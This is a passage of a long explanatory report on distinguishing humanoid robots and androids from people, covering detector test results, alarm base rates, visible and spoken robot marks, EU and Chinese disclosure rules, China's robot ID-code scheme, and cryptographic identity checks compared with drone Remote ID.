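AENet's result is the most worrying because it rejected nearly every frame of the robot in the edited clips but accepted every frame of the same robot in the direct recording. That recording lasts only ten seconds, so the 100 percent acceptance rate is not a reliable estimate, but the result shows that a change in recording conditions can reverse the outcome. MiniFASNet detected the robot every time, perhaps partly because its input covers a wider area, which included the robot's neck and cables. However, it also rejected about one in seven real people.

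Chen and Xu also tried six deepfake detectors, which look for traces of digital editing. Three flagged nearly every robot frame, and two flagged fewer than 7 percent. When given only the face, three of the six rated real footage of the robot as more fake than a computer-generated video of it. The real footage contained no editing, so they were apparently reacting to how unlike a human face the robot's face looked.

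This robot's face is plainly artificial, so the results don't show how well the detectors would work on a silicone-skinned android. Chen and Xu know of no earlier presentation attack study on a robot face that moves and talks, and there seems to be none on a realistic android. Earlier collections include mannequin heads, but these stay still. The detectors would probably do worse on an android, because better skin and hidden machinery would remove the differences that let them detect this robot. Asking the android to turn its head or touch its cheek might not help either. Those movements can expose a live deepfake by breaking up the generated image, but a robot's face is solid and stays intact.

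### When a detector takes a robot for a person

The opposite mistake, taking a robot for a person, may already be more common. *Performance Evaluation of Human Detection Systems for Robot Safety*, by Shackleford, Cheok and colleagues, explains that developers build person detectors because more and more people share a workspace with robots. A detector trained on labelled images of people but not humanoids has no correct label for a humanoid. *From COCO to COCO-FP* (2024) shows that common detectors also mistake background items they weren't trained on for familiar objects, and that their performance drops significantly on images with many such items. The study did not test humanoids.

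The face-detection program that Chen and Xu used found a face in all 1,565 frames from their videos of the physical robot, even though no viewer would take that face for human. Li and colleagues found that software for tracking human bodies also worked well on humanoids, and was more reliable across different models than software made for robots. Neither program is designed to decide whether a figure is human, but a security camera or visitor counter that relies on either could count a robot as a person.

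Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HumanoidPose*, point out that a human body model does not match a robot's actual joints. The two findings are compatible, because a body model can follow a robot's outline well enough to redraw its movement and still get the joint angles wrong. Their own system uses a separate humanoid detector, and they trained the joint estimation again for each robot model. Their data cover 13 robot models.

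*Real-Time Visual Tracking and Identification for a Team of Homogeneous Humanoid Robots* (2018) reports that ready-made detectors existed for people but not for humanoids. The robot football team it describes needed its robots to tell each other from the human referee, so it trained its own detector, which worked best at 1 to 5 metres while the observing robot stood still. A detector can therefore be trained to label humanoids, but examples of bare machines won't teach it to recognise a clothed android.

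Mistaking a humanoid for a person is mostly harmless for a car and can even be safer, because the car brakes and avoids hitting a heavy machine that may have people next to it. Unnecessary braking can also be dangerous, because the driver behind may not expect it. Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Panic-Stopped at a Bus Ad* claims that a driverless taxi stopped for an actor's picture on a bus, though the cause is unconfirmed. There seems to be no published figure for how often a car's software labels a humanoid as a pedestrian.

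A headcount, by contrast, can go wrong if it includes robots. Suppose 40 people and two humanoids are in a shop when a fire breaks out, and a camera at the exit counts 40 figures leaving. If both robots walked out, two people are still inside and nobody is looking for them. In a collapsed building, a rescue team could lose time digging towards a humanlike shape. Breathing sensors can help because trapped people move little, and engineers have worked on rescue robots that measure breathing as well as body position. A door that unlocks for any approaching person may let a robot in. *I-Robot* warns that a clothed humanoid on security video could create a false alibi for someone who was elsewhere.

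### Why most alarms would be wrong

Suppose a city installs a robot detector in a station where 100,000 figures pass each day, 10 of them robots. The detector catches 99 percent of robots and wrongly flags 1 percent of people. On an average day it flags 9.9 of the 10 robots and about 1,000 of the 99,990 people:

share of flags that are correct = 9.9 / (9.9 + 999.9) ≈ 1%

About 99 of every 100 figures the detector flags are human. The detector is adequate by present standards. MiniFASNet, with an error rate of 13.6 percent, would flag about 13,600 people a day at the same station. Even if it caught all 10 robots, fewer than one flag in 1,300 would be correct.

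For half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one person in 10,000. But if 1,000 of the 100,000 figures were robots, half the flags would be right with the detector as it is. A system that works well in a warehouse full of humanoids can therefore be useless in a station.

A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. A different detector with the same error rates, applied only to the flagged figures, would leave about 10 robots and 10 people flagged. But the errors are often linked. A thick coat hides both body heat and knee movement, and a person whose walk confuses one gait detector will probably confuse another.

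For the same reason, detectors wrongly flag some groups of people more often than others. Suppose 2 percent of passers-by have an artificial leg, a walking aid or an unusual gait, and the detector wrongly flags 20 percent of them but only 0.6 percent of everyone else. Its overall error rate is still about 1 percent, but someone in the first group who passes twice a day, five days a week, would be wrongly flagged twice a week on average. These rates are invented, and there seem to be no measured ones for these groups. *Vision-based Perception System for Automated Delivery Robot-Pedestrians Interactions* (2025) says that people with mobility aids and groups of children pose extra difficulties for delivery robots, which makes uneven errors plausible.

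Other sensors would cause problems for people who wear prostheses. An artificial arm is cooler than a living one, and a silicone nose or ear lacks the water that short-wave infrared detects. *Multispectral Biometrics System Framework* treated facial prostheses as attacks in its test, so a gate trained the same way could reject a patient who wears one after surgery, even when it is working as designed.

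A flag from such a detector can justify a second look by staff, who can usually tell a robot from a person up close, but it is too weak a reason to refuse someone entry or accuse them. A mistake can do more harm if other machines act on the flag. *Multi-Class Human/Object Detection on Robot Manipulators using Proprioceptive Sensing* (2025), a study of robot arms that identify what they touch, warns that a robot may mistake hard parts of the human body for objects and fail to take necessary precautions. A robot or vehicle that is unsure whether a figure is human should therefore treat it as a person.

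## Visible marks, voices and spoken disclosure

A maker can build in a sign that identifies a robot as a machine to bystanders and sensors. Most humanoids sold today look like machines up close, so such signs matter most on androids, machine-looking humanoids that wear clothes, and any robot that speaks with a human-sounding voice.

### What a mark has to do

Bystanders often get only a glance at a robot, so they have to notice its mark at once. Small children who can't read and blind people must also be able to understand it. The mark has to keep working when it is dirty or scratched. It should be hard for an owner to remove, and people must not wear it.

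Suppose 10 of the 1,000 figures in a shopping street are robots, each with a green light on its chest. If five of the people wear similar lights on their jackets, a third of the green lights belong to people. Someone who mistakes a person for a robot may push past them or ignore their call for help.

Missing marks cause a different problem. If nine of the 10 robots carry the mark and no people do, only one of the 991 unmarked figures is a robot. The chance that an unmarked figure is a robot is then about 0.1 percent, compared with 1 percent for any figure when there are no marks. Marks prevent honest confusion much better than they prevent fraud, because people who have learned to rely on the mark will trust an unmarked figure more than before, which helps anyone who removes the mark in order to deceive.

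No one seems to have compared different marks on humanoids, so the judgements in this table come only from how each one works.

| Mark | Noticed at a glance | Clear to a young child | Works for a blind person | Survives dirt and tampering | Rare on people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanical face or unnatural skin colour | yes, from the front | probably | no | mostly, but a mask hides it | no, because of costumes |
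| Light | yes, except in bright sun | only after learning | no | no | no |
| Text or symbol | only nearby | a symbol, after learning | only by touch | partly | no |
| Artificial-sounding voice | once the robot speaks | probably | yes | dirt yes, tampering no | mostly |
| Spoken statement | once the robot speaks | in the child's language | yes | dirt yes, tampering no | yes |

### Faces, lights and text

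A mechanical face, or skin in a colour that no person has, identifies an android as a robot even when it has no power. Without such a mark, an android lying on a shop floor with an empty battery looks like someone who has collapsed, and its lights and voice can't correct that impression. But a mechanical look doesn't convince everyone that they are seeing a robot, as the reaction to XPENG's IRON showed.

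The face also has to look artificial at a distance. HokMind, a Chinese company founded in 2026, has presented robots whose faces are almost indistinguishable from real ones at a distance, according to 72news.ru's *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026). A pedestrian across the street would not notice small seams or slightly glassy eyes. Colouring the hands and the back of the head as well would help people approaching from behind recognise the robot.

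A light is easier to see at night, but robots already use lights for other messages. In *FIT guidelines*, a design booklet from Delft University of Technology, Høystad (2026) suggests light strips to show that a robot is stopping and car-like indicators to show that it is turning. Høystad also warns that flashing lights, scrolling text and constant animation together create visual noise. A light that means "robot" would therefore need a colour and position that makers use for nothing else, and it would have to look different from bicycle lamps and illuminated clothing. Someone could still cover it with a strip of tape.

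Text takes up more room than one might expect. A person with normal eyesight can just read a letter that spans 5 arcminutes, or a twelfth of a degree. The letter height h needed at a distance d is

h = d × tan(5′) ≈ 0.0015 × d

The smallest legible letters are 1.5 centimetres high at 10 metres and about 4.5 centimetres high at 30 metres, and comfortable reading takes at least twice that height. The word "ROBOT" in letters 10 centimetres high would fill most of a humanoid's chest. A coat would hide it, and anyone can print the same word on a T-shirt. A symbol takes less space and works across languages, but people must first learn it. Høystad advises designers to assume that a company logo alone means nothing to a passer-by, and the same probably applies to a new robot symbol in its first years.

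### Voices and spoken statements

A voice reaches people who can't see the robot or aren't looking at it. Schneier and Raghavan (2025), in *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic*, propose passing every talking machine's speech through a ring modulator, the device used to create the Daleks' voices in the television series *Doctor Who*. They want listeners to recognise the sound within a second, in any language. They suggest a standard frequency between 30 and 80 hertz and an effect strength of at least 20 percent.

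A ring modulator multiplies the voice by a steady low tone. If one component of the voice has frequency v and the tone has frequency m, the result contains two new frequencies:

cos(2πvt) × cos(2πmt) = ½ cos(2π(v + m)t) + ½ cos(2π(v − m)t)

Multiplying a voice by a 30-hertz tone turns a component at 200 hertz into two, at 170 and 230 hertz. The components of a spoken vowel normally have frequencies that are multiples of a single base frequency. The shifted components do not fit this pattern, so the voice sounds rough and metallic. The calculation is simple enough for a robot to do while it speaks.

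Schneier and Raghavan claim that the effect leaves speech intelligible, but they report no listening test. Several people who commented on the essay said the samples sounded like a bad phone connection, and one with slightly poor hearing could barely follow the version with the strongest effect. A few comments can't show how common these problems are, but they are a reason to test the effect on older listeners in noisy rooms before making it compulsory. People who have lost their larynx may speak through a device that gives them a flat, buzzing voice, and other people speak through a computer. If the public learned to treat every such voice as a robot's, these people would be mistaken for robots.

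A spoken statement such as "I am a robot" is more exact, but it helps only once the robot speaks, and only people who can hear it and know the language. In a busy shop, the robot would also have to work out who had just arrived, or repeat the statement all day. Google's Duplex, a telephone system, imitated human "umms" and "errs" while the company promised to tell people it was artificial. Discussing Duplex, Roger Moore, a speech researcher quoted by Dazed, thought a clearly artificial voice would make the announcement unnecessary.

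A spoken statement is still useful when a robot is teleoperated. If a remote employee speaks through an android in an artificial voice, the voice correctly suggests that the body is a machine but wrongly suggests that the speaker is one too. A sentence or a display can explain that a person is speaking through a machine. Høystad recommends screens or icons that show whether a robot is driving itself or someone is controlling it. On a humanoid, they would show people something they can't reliably work out by watching it.

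### Early proposals and California's law

In 2010 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, helped bring together experts who wrote five principles for robotics. Under the fourth, designers should not use a robot's appearance to deceive vulnerable users, and should make clear that it is a machine. The principles had no legal force.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, proposed a law in his 2016 article *Turing's Red Flag*. He named it after a British law of 1865 that required someone to walk in front of a motor vehicle with a red flag. Walsh's law would require designers to make an autonomous system unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and would require the system to identify itself at the start of every interaction.

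California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is much narrower. It forbids using an automated online account to mislead people about its artificial identity to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. Those who clearly disclose the bot avoid liability. The law applies to online communication, so it does not cover an android that serves customers in a shop. A newer California law, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with AI if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. Legislators wrote it with apps in mind, and it is unclear how far it covers a talking android.

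### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act has required providers, the companies that develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, to design the system so that people know they are interacting with AI. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The grace period until 2 December 2026 covers only the machine-readable marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market, so it does not delay the disclosure requirement for robots.

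The European Commission (2026) lists humanoid robots among the systems covered by its guidelines of 20 July 2026. The guidelines are not binding (Mondaq, *Time Running Out As AI Transparency Guidelines Published*, 2026), and the final interpretation rests with the EU's Court of Justice, but they show how regulators are likely to interpret the rules at first.

A provider need not tell people that they are interacting with an AI system if this is already obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The European Commission limits this exception to cases that leave almost no doubt. A robot's nature is more obvious if its mechanical parts are visible and less obvious if it closely imitates a living being. The provider cannot rely on the exception if the people who might meet the robot include children, older people or people with disabilities for whom its nature is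 less obvious.

Under this reading, even the maker of a humanoid with a bare metal shell should probably add a disclosure before the robot works in a shop, because a blind customer cannot see the shell and the voice may sound human. In the guidelines' example, a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal does not qualify as obvious. A realistic android would even more clearly fail to qualify.

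Providers may choose how to disclose, but must do so by the first interaction. A single prominent notice is usually enough. The European Commission also expects providers to give reminders where people may form attachments, as with AI companions, and to disclose whenever someone asks what the system is or seems confused about it. Tones alone are not enough, and neither are machine-readable marks that people can't perceive or a vague word such as "assistant".

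The article has several gaps for humanlike robots. The duty depends on a two-way exchange, so it probably doesn't protect someone who walks past an android sitting silently in a window. It also binds the provider, not a shop that later covers a metal humanoid with a coat and wig. And because it concerns interaction with an AI system, it may not apply when a human operator does all the robot's talking and controls its gestures. But a human's ability to step in doesn't by itself remove the duty.

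Article 50 separately requires organisations that use emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it. A European care home that used the U1's emotion recognition would probably have to tell visitors both that the U1 is a robot and that it uses emotion recognition.

### China's guidelines and proposed standard

On 30 November 2026 China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical guidelines for developing intelligent robots. Global Times' *China issues ethical guidelines for intelligent robot R&D to promote responsible innovation* reports that these robots must carry prominent, easily recognised identification and must not conceal that they are not human. ITHome's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则* reports that the guidelines define intelligent robots as those that sense, decide and act on their own in changing surroundings, whatever their shape.

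Wen (2026), in *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发*, reports that developers must also not deliberately imitate human identity in a way that leads to misidentification. The condition about misidentification seems to allow plainly marked androids. UBTECH's plan to copy a designated person's face and voice for some U1 owners is a harder case, especially because some of those owners would be children.

Two days later, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed going further with a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoids. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, report that robots would have to indicate that they are robots the whole time they are switched on. The standard would also require a unique code that no one can alter. The ministry opened the plan for comment from 3 to 9 December, together with plans for eight other humanoid standards.

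No draft of this rule exists yet. N1's *Kina uvodi obavezne etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (2026) explains that officials asked whether work on the standard should begin, and that each project has 18 months for drafting. If drafting began at once, it would end around the middle of 2028. UBTECH plans to mass-produce androids in 2027, so many could reach buyers before a standard exists. N1 adds that UBTECH, Unitree and AgiBot are among the main drafters. They know what is practical to build, but UBTECH also has a commercial reason to prefer a discreet mark.

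The published summaries do not specify how a robot should show that it is a robot. A light or other visible feature could do so continuously, while constant spoken announcements would be too irritating. Requiring a continuous signal would cover a silent android in a shop window, which Article 50 probably does not. But if the requirement applied only while the power was on, it would not cover an android whose battery had run out on the shop floor. Drafters could solve this by requiring a feature that works without electricity.

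ISO is also developing *Design guidelines for biomimetic humanoid agent*. The document is at an early stage and will contain general design principles without detailed requirements, so it is unlikely to settle which mark robots should carry.

### What disclosure does to people's behaviour

Disclosure can make people less cooperative. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with either a person or a program. In each round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the partner does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers told some players the truth about their partner and misled others. Players cooperated more with programs they believed to be human than with real people. The programs lost this advantage when players knew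 they were playing a program, and players remained reluctant to cooperate with them as the game went on.

The result gives makers a commercial reason to hide that a machine is a machine. That is an argument for compulsory disclosure, since an honest maker could otherwise lose business to a dishonest one. But the result may have little relevance to most humanoids. The players saw no body, whereas a customer facing a metal robot already knows what it is, so a label should change little. Disclosure would mainly disadvantage androids and telephone voices. No equivalent experiment seems to have tested whether knowing that a realistic android is a machine changes how often people follow its directions or accept its help.

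Høystad tested the Delft booklet's advice on displaying a robot's owner and purpose by showing 62 people AI-generated images of robots that did or did not follow it. The robots that followed it received significantly higher acceptance ratings, which is some evidence that information on a robot can help. Very little of this carries over to androids. The booklet is for mobile robots without human form, which nobody would mistake for a person, and the participants judged pictures instead of meeting moving machines. They also rated how clear the robot's owner and purpose were, not whether they could tell it was a robot.

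Høystad also cites a 2022 study by Inoue and colleagues in which displaying a delivery robot's status and speed reduced pedestrians' anxiety. This suggests that people want to know what a robot is about to do as well as what it is, and an identity light alone would show only what it is.

### Whether robots should look human at all

A visible mark can correct the belief that a robot is a person, but some researchers object to humanlike looks even when everyone knows the robot is a machine. In *Responsible Humanoids*, Lemaignan, Moon and colleagues (2026) argue that a robot's gaze, tone and gestures trigger the habits people use to read each other's intentions, so people trust the robot before they have seen whether it is reliable. The group includes ethicists and roboticists, and its lead author works for the robot maker PAL Robotics. Their concern covers humanoids in general, not just androids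 with silicone skin.

Lemaignan and colleagues expect several harms to follow. People who overestimate a humanoid may stand too close or wait too long to intervene when it malfunctions. A robot that appears to care may encourage attachment while a distant company controls its aims and data. Its eye contact can feel friendly while its camera records someone without their consent. The researchers support these claims with earlier research and run no experiment of their own, so the paper doesn't show how large the effects are or how much appearance alone contributes to them.

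Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether knowing that something is a robot weakens people's automatic response to it. If it does, a good mark would remove most of the harm. If people keep responding to a kind face they know is silicone, labels won't help much, and makers would have to change the face or the behaviour. One respondent in *What should the norms around AI voices be*, an online forum discussion, takes the second view, arguing that people are built to treat anything that seems human as a person and can't simply switch this off, so machines should sound robotic.

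Defenders of human features can argue that a robot with a head and eyes could learn the signals that pedestrians exchange. This argument supports a head that turns and eyes that show where the robot is looking, but not skin with pores and fingerprints. Critics can add that a glance misleads people if the robot has not detected them. Designers could address this by making the eyes move towards a person only after the sensors have detected them.

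The evidence on humanlike robots in care is mixed. Lemaignan and colleagues accept that robots for autistic children benefit from humanlike form, but they also cite research in which some older people who lived alone found certain robot companions infantilising and undignified. A defender can reply that some people's dislike is no reason to deny a companion to others who want one, and Lemaignan and colleagues themselves call for personal choice. Critics answer that a care home may make that choice for its residents, and that a resident with dementia may forget that the companion is a machine, in which case even a clear mark gives little protection.

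The argument from choice works best for an adult who buys an android for a private home. The buyer knows what it is and may want it because it looks human. The forum discussion includes a similar argument about voices, that companies may offer the most compelling voice if users want it. The opening post of *What should the norms around AI voices be* objects that a company could test small variations to increase engagement and end up with the most persuasive voice. A buyer who chooses a pleasant companion may not have chosen one tuned to keep them talking.

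China's plans address this second problem by regulating how robots behave instead of how they look. The science ministry's guidelines forbid developers to optimise for longer use or stronger attachment, and Global Times reports that companion robots must offer a way to end the relationship. The proposed standard, Global Times reports, would add a one-touch switch for the emotional mode and require users to confirm any intimate contact in advance. Under these measures, adults could still own a humanlike companion, but its maker would be limited in how it could use their attachment.

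An owner cannot choose on behalf of visitors, neighbours or people in the street. In public, the communication argument justifies human gestures but not human-looking skin, so an android there should have at least one plainly artificial feature that clothing doesn't cover. The main objection is that such a feature might make a companion android less comforting. This would be easy to test by giving some care home residents an android with natural-looking hands and others the same android with grey hands.

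## Registration numbers and electronic proof of identity

An identity code links a robot to a record of which robot it is and who is responsible for it, whereas a visible mark can only show a passer-by that it is a robot. People mostly recognise machine-looking humanoids as robots anyway, so for these the code is useful mainly after something has gone wrong. With androids, people may also hope to use the code to tell robots from humans, but it is much less reliable for that.

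### China's 29-character code

China has the largest registration scheme for humanoids. Huanqiu reports that the committee running it, which is under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), called for cooperation on identity management in February 2026. According to VietTimes' *Trung Quốc thiết lập “căn cước số” cho robot hình người*, the scheme's platform launched on 22 May, along with a standard for managing humanoids from production to recycling. Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026) explains the four parts of the ID code.

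| Part | Characters | What it identifies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country | 2 | place of origin |
| Maker | 4 | the company responsible |
| Model | 6 | model and technical specifications |
| Serial number | 17 | the individual robot |

Anyone can scan the code with a phone to see the robot's maker, model and production date. Guangming Daily says the model part shows when the robot was produced. But all units of a model share those six characters, so the exact date must come from the serial number or the record.

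Reports differ on whether the code contains only digits. Guangming Daily says it does, while *China Wants Humanoid Robots to Carry IDs as Mass Production Nears* (Ticong, 2026) describes a mix of digits and English letters. Xinhua's Chinese report uses the word for "characters", which fits the mix better. Either format can cover plenty of makers, since four digits allow 10,000 codes and four letters or digits allow about 1.7 million.

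Before the scheme, large makers had their own codes, so one company's systems could not easily recognise another's robots. VietTimes reports that the new standard must be compatible with those codes. The makers also have a say in the rules. MIIT's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2026) names Wang Xingxing of Unitree and Peng Zhihui of AgiBot among the deputy chairs.

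At launch, the platform covered more than 100 companies and had assigned codes to more than 28,000 robots of over 200 models, according to Global Times' *‘ID cards’ for humanoid robots to strengthen domestic industry*. VietTimes counts over 140 Chinese makers and 330 models in 2025, so the platform covered roughly 70 percent of the makers and 60 percent of the models. The share of robots with codes is less certain. If the ministry's figure of 40,000 units by the end of June is a running total, the share was at least 70 percent. If it covers only the first half of 2026, the share was closer to half.

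A code in the database doesn't prove that the robot carries a label. Unitree says all its machines are connected to the platform, but no one has published how many robots carry a code that a bystander can scan.

### One robot from factory to scrapyard

The standard requires a humanoid's maker to give it a unique code that no one may change and to keep quality records from the start of production. Every humanoid sold or used in China must then be registered in the product information system. That wording also covers imported robots.

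While the robot works, the platform can record its operation and maintenance. Liu Chuanhou, chief operating officer of a humanoid robot centre in Hubei province, told reporters that after a breakdown, staff could use the code to find these records, locate the fault and decide who was liable. Xie Shaofeng, who chairs the ministry's committee, argues that without reliable real-time data it is hard to tell a user's mistake from a product defect. The argument is sound, but if the data come only from the maker's software, the maker controls the evidence about its own liability.

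If a knee drive fails, the service company must get authorisation, relink the code to the robot and repeat the tests, according to Xinhua's Chinese report. The tests are repeated because a robot with a new drive or main computer may move differently even though its number is the same. The report doesn't specify which parts count as important or exactly who gives authorisation. If the maker gives it, the maker could use the rule to shut out independent repair shops.

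Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports that makers must recall products when they discover a common defect. The part of the code that identifies the model helps them find every unit of that model. But a defect often affects only units with a certain batch of parts or software version, and neither appears in the code. For a precise recall, the record must list both and be updated after every repair.

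At the end of the robot's life, its owner or a recycler must erase the stored data and remove all links to accounts and other systems. The standard bans refurbishing and reselling scrapped robots, but not selling working ones. Ticong notes that a later owner could check the robot's service history through its code.

### How binding the scheme is

Guangming Daily reports that only group standards exist so far for the robot ID code, and that officials are still preparing mandatory national ones. Under China's Standardization Law, associations issue group standards for their members and anyone else who chooses to adopt them, and only a mandatory national standard binds every maker. Other sources describe the code as already compulsory or as national policy. Xinhua describes a strict rule of "no code, no market access", Biometric Update calls the code mandatory, and Jiang, in *China to give every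 humanoid robot a digital ID*, describes it as new national policy.

The ministry's later documents support the second account. Xinhua reported that its draft plan for humanoid standards, published in August 2026, listed the definition of a unique identifier, the coding rules and the recognition method among the standards to be developed. The ethics standard, which would require a code that no one can alter, was still a proposal in MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026). In December 2026 the code was therefore legally voluntary, and "no code, no market access" applied only to those who had adopted the standard. A city or shopping centre could still require a code in its contracts.

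Sources give conflicting start dates because the 28,000 codes belong to the voluntary scheme, while numbering under a national standard has not begun. Three days before the launch, Ticong cited China Daily's statement that official numbering would begin after the release of national standards. Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) still placed the "ID cards" in the future. Given the drafting time, the ethics standard is unlikely to make codes compulsory before mid-2028.

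The future rule may also leave out some robots. Jiang describes the scheme as covering bipedal robots, which would exclude humanoids on wheels. The August draft's definition of a humanoid doesn't mention legs. It requires a humanlike form and abilities, but it also requires the robot to carry out complex tasks autonomously, so a maker could argue that it excludes an android under full remote control.

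### Why a scannable code can be copied

Someone can photograph the printed code on the Wuhan robot, print a copy and stick it on another robot of the same model. The copy contains the same information as the original, so a phone that scans it will show a genuine record with a clean history. A register that rejects unknown numbers makes codes harder to invent, but if a maker numbers its units in order, anyone with one real code can guess others.

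A digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check, would stop invented codes. The four parts of China's code use all 29 characters and leave no separate space for a signature. A common type of signature is 64 bytes long, or about 100 letters and digits, which would fit in a square barcode. The register could then sign each robot's details, and a phone could check them without a network connection. This would not stop someone from copying a real robot's barcode, because a photograph of it copies the signature too.

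The register's operators could look for copies by checking whether the same number is scanned in two distant cities, such as Wuhan and Beijing, within an hour. This works only if people scan both robots and the register records where they did so. A radio chip that always sends the same number has the same weakness as a label, because an attacker can record the number and play it back.

A robot could prove its identity the way many passports do. A border officer's reader can check that a government signed the data on a passport's chip, but a perfect copy of the data would pass that check. Many passport chips therefore also hold a secret key, which they use to prove they are genuine without revealing the key.

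### Challenge and response

The method uses a pair of keys. The private key stays inside a chip built to resist attempts to read it out. The chip signs messages with this key, and anyone can be given the public key to check the signatures. The register links the public key to the robot's code in a certificate, a short file with an expiry date and the register's own signature.

Suppose a door in the shopping centre has to check the robot:

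1. The door's reader picks a new random number, called the challenge, and sends it to the robot with the reader's own name.
2. The robot's chip signs the challenge together with the reader's name, the robot's code and the time.
3. The robot sends back the signature, the signed details and its certificate.
4. The reader checks the register's signature on the certificate, the expiry date and a list of cancelled certificates.
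5. The reader uses the public key in the certificate to check the robot's signature, and confirms that the challenge is the one it has just sent.

In symbols, the robot computes

s = Sign(private key, challenge + reader + code + time)

and the reader accepts s only if the public key confirms it for exactly those details. Copying an old answer doesn't help an attacker, because the next challenge will be different. With challenges of 128 random bits, an attacker who had recorded a million answers would have about a 3 in 10³³ chance that the next challenge matched one of them. Including the reader's name stops a dishonest shop from passing off an answer meant for its own door as one meant for another.

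A bystander's phone could run the same check. It would need a recent list of cancelled certificates and the register's public key, which an app could store. The phone would not need to contact a server during the check.

If someone extracts a robot's private key, or a broken chip goes missing, the owner or maker reports it and the register adds the certificate to the cancelled list. A technician then fits a new chip, which generates a new key pair, and the register issues a new certificate for the same permanent code. In the Chinese scheme, the natural time to do this would be when a service company relinks the code to the robot after a repair. Published accounts of the scheme don't mention such keys, and "unalterable" could mean only that the number is hard to scratch off.

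Cancellations take time to reach offline readers. If a door downloads the cancellation list once a day, a cancelled robot may still get in for up to a day. Certificates that expire after a week keep a cancelled robot from getting in for longer than that, even if a reader never gets the list, but a legitimate robot that has been without a network connection for eight days also fails the check. A hospital entrance should probably use a short expiry period, and a farm with poor reception a longer one.

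### What a valid key leaves open

An attacker can relay an answer without breaking any cryptography. A device next to the door passes the challenge over the internet to an accomplice near a genuine robot, and the genuine robot's answer travels back. Thieves open cars in a similar way by extending the range of a key that is still inside the owner's house. The reader can defend itself by measuring how long the answer takes. Radio waves travel about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so the greatest possible distance is

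d = c × (t − p) / 2

where c is the speed of light, t is the time between challenge and answer, and p is the time the chip needs to compute its answer. An unexplained microsecond adds 150 metres. To confirm that a robot is within 10 metres, the timing error has to stay below about 67 nanoseconds. Ordinary Bluetooth messages are too irregular for this, but the ultra-wideband radio in some phones and car keys can do it.

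Even when an answer comes from nearby, it does not show which figure sent it. If an android and three people stand at a door, the chip reader can confirm only that a chip with the right key is close by. A light on the robot could flash a pattern computed from the challenge, so that a camera could match the answer to a body. Someone could also remove the chip and carry it in a pocket or build it into another robot. Mounting the chip on the robot's main computer makes this harder, but not impossible for someone with time and tools.

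A robot's key identifies it but does not show that the robot is safe or that the person controlling it has permission. A stolen robot's key stays valid until somebody reports the theft. A robot running an attacker's software can also pass an identity check if the attacker can make its chip sign the response. If a maker puts the same key in a whole product line, anyone who extracts it from one robot can impersonate every unit.

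The simplest way to evade the system is to remove the chip or turn off its radio. The robot then gives no answer, so the system can't distinguish it from a person.

### Drone Remote ID

The closest precedent is Remote ID, a kind of electronic number plate for drones. In *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires most drones to broadcast identifying information by radio, using a signal that ordinary phones can receive. At least once a second, a drone with built-in equipment sends an identifier, its position, altitude and speed, the position of its control station, the time and any emergency status. A drone with an add-on module sends its take-off point instead of the control station's position. Owners may fly drones without this equipment in areas the FAA has approved for the purpose.

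The broadcast does not contain the owner's name. The FAA holds the registration records and gives authorised police and security agencies access to them. The same arrangement would suit robots, because a bystander could report a number without learning who owns the machine.

The FAA requires equipment that resists tampering, but does not require drones to sign their messages. A cheap radio chip can therefore broadcast a false number or a drone that isn't there, and hobbyists have published software that does this. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has designed a remedy called DRIP. In *DRIP Entity Tag (DET) for Unmanned Aircraft System Remote ID* (2023), Moskowitz, Card and colleagues derive part of the drone's identifier from its public key:

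identifier = prefix + registry + algorithm + hash(public key)

A hash is a short fingerprint of a longer piece of data. Someone who copies the identifier can't sign with it, because they lack the matching private key. The identifier is 16 bytes long and fits into the existing message.

A drone broadcasts without first receiving a request, so DRIP cannot use a fresh challenge. *DRIP Entity Tag Authentication Formats and Protocols for Broadcast Remote Identification* (2024), by Wiethuechter, Card and Moskowitz, has the drone sign its position messages along with the start and end of the period in which the signature is valid. An attacker can replay a recent message, but it will contain the old position. A receiver that can see the drone can compare that position with the drone's actual one. The FAA rule doesn't require drones to use DRIP.

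Drone operators were due to comply with Remote ID by September 2023, but the FAA held back enforcement until March 2024, partly because add-on modules were hard to get. *Drones: Actions Needed to Better Support Remote Identification in the National Airspace* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that several of the police agencies interviewed knew little about Remote ID or how it could help them. The FAA was developing a tool to give police the registration data, but had no plan or timetable for releasing it. A robot's registration number would likewise be of little use until someone with authority could look it up quickly. Guangming Daily reports that police in Macau took away a humanoid in March 2026 after it startled passers-by. A scan showing its maker and model would not have told the officers who was operating it.

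Drone receivers also cannot measure compliance on their own, because they detect only drones that broadcast. Researchers need cameras, radar or observers to count the others. This is fairly easy because a flying object with four rotors is plainly a drone, and if it isn't broadcasting, there is reason to suspect a violation. The same reasoning works for a metal humanoid but not for an android, which could be mistaken for a person, since people don't broadcast either.

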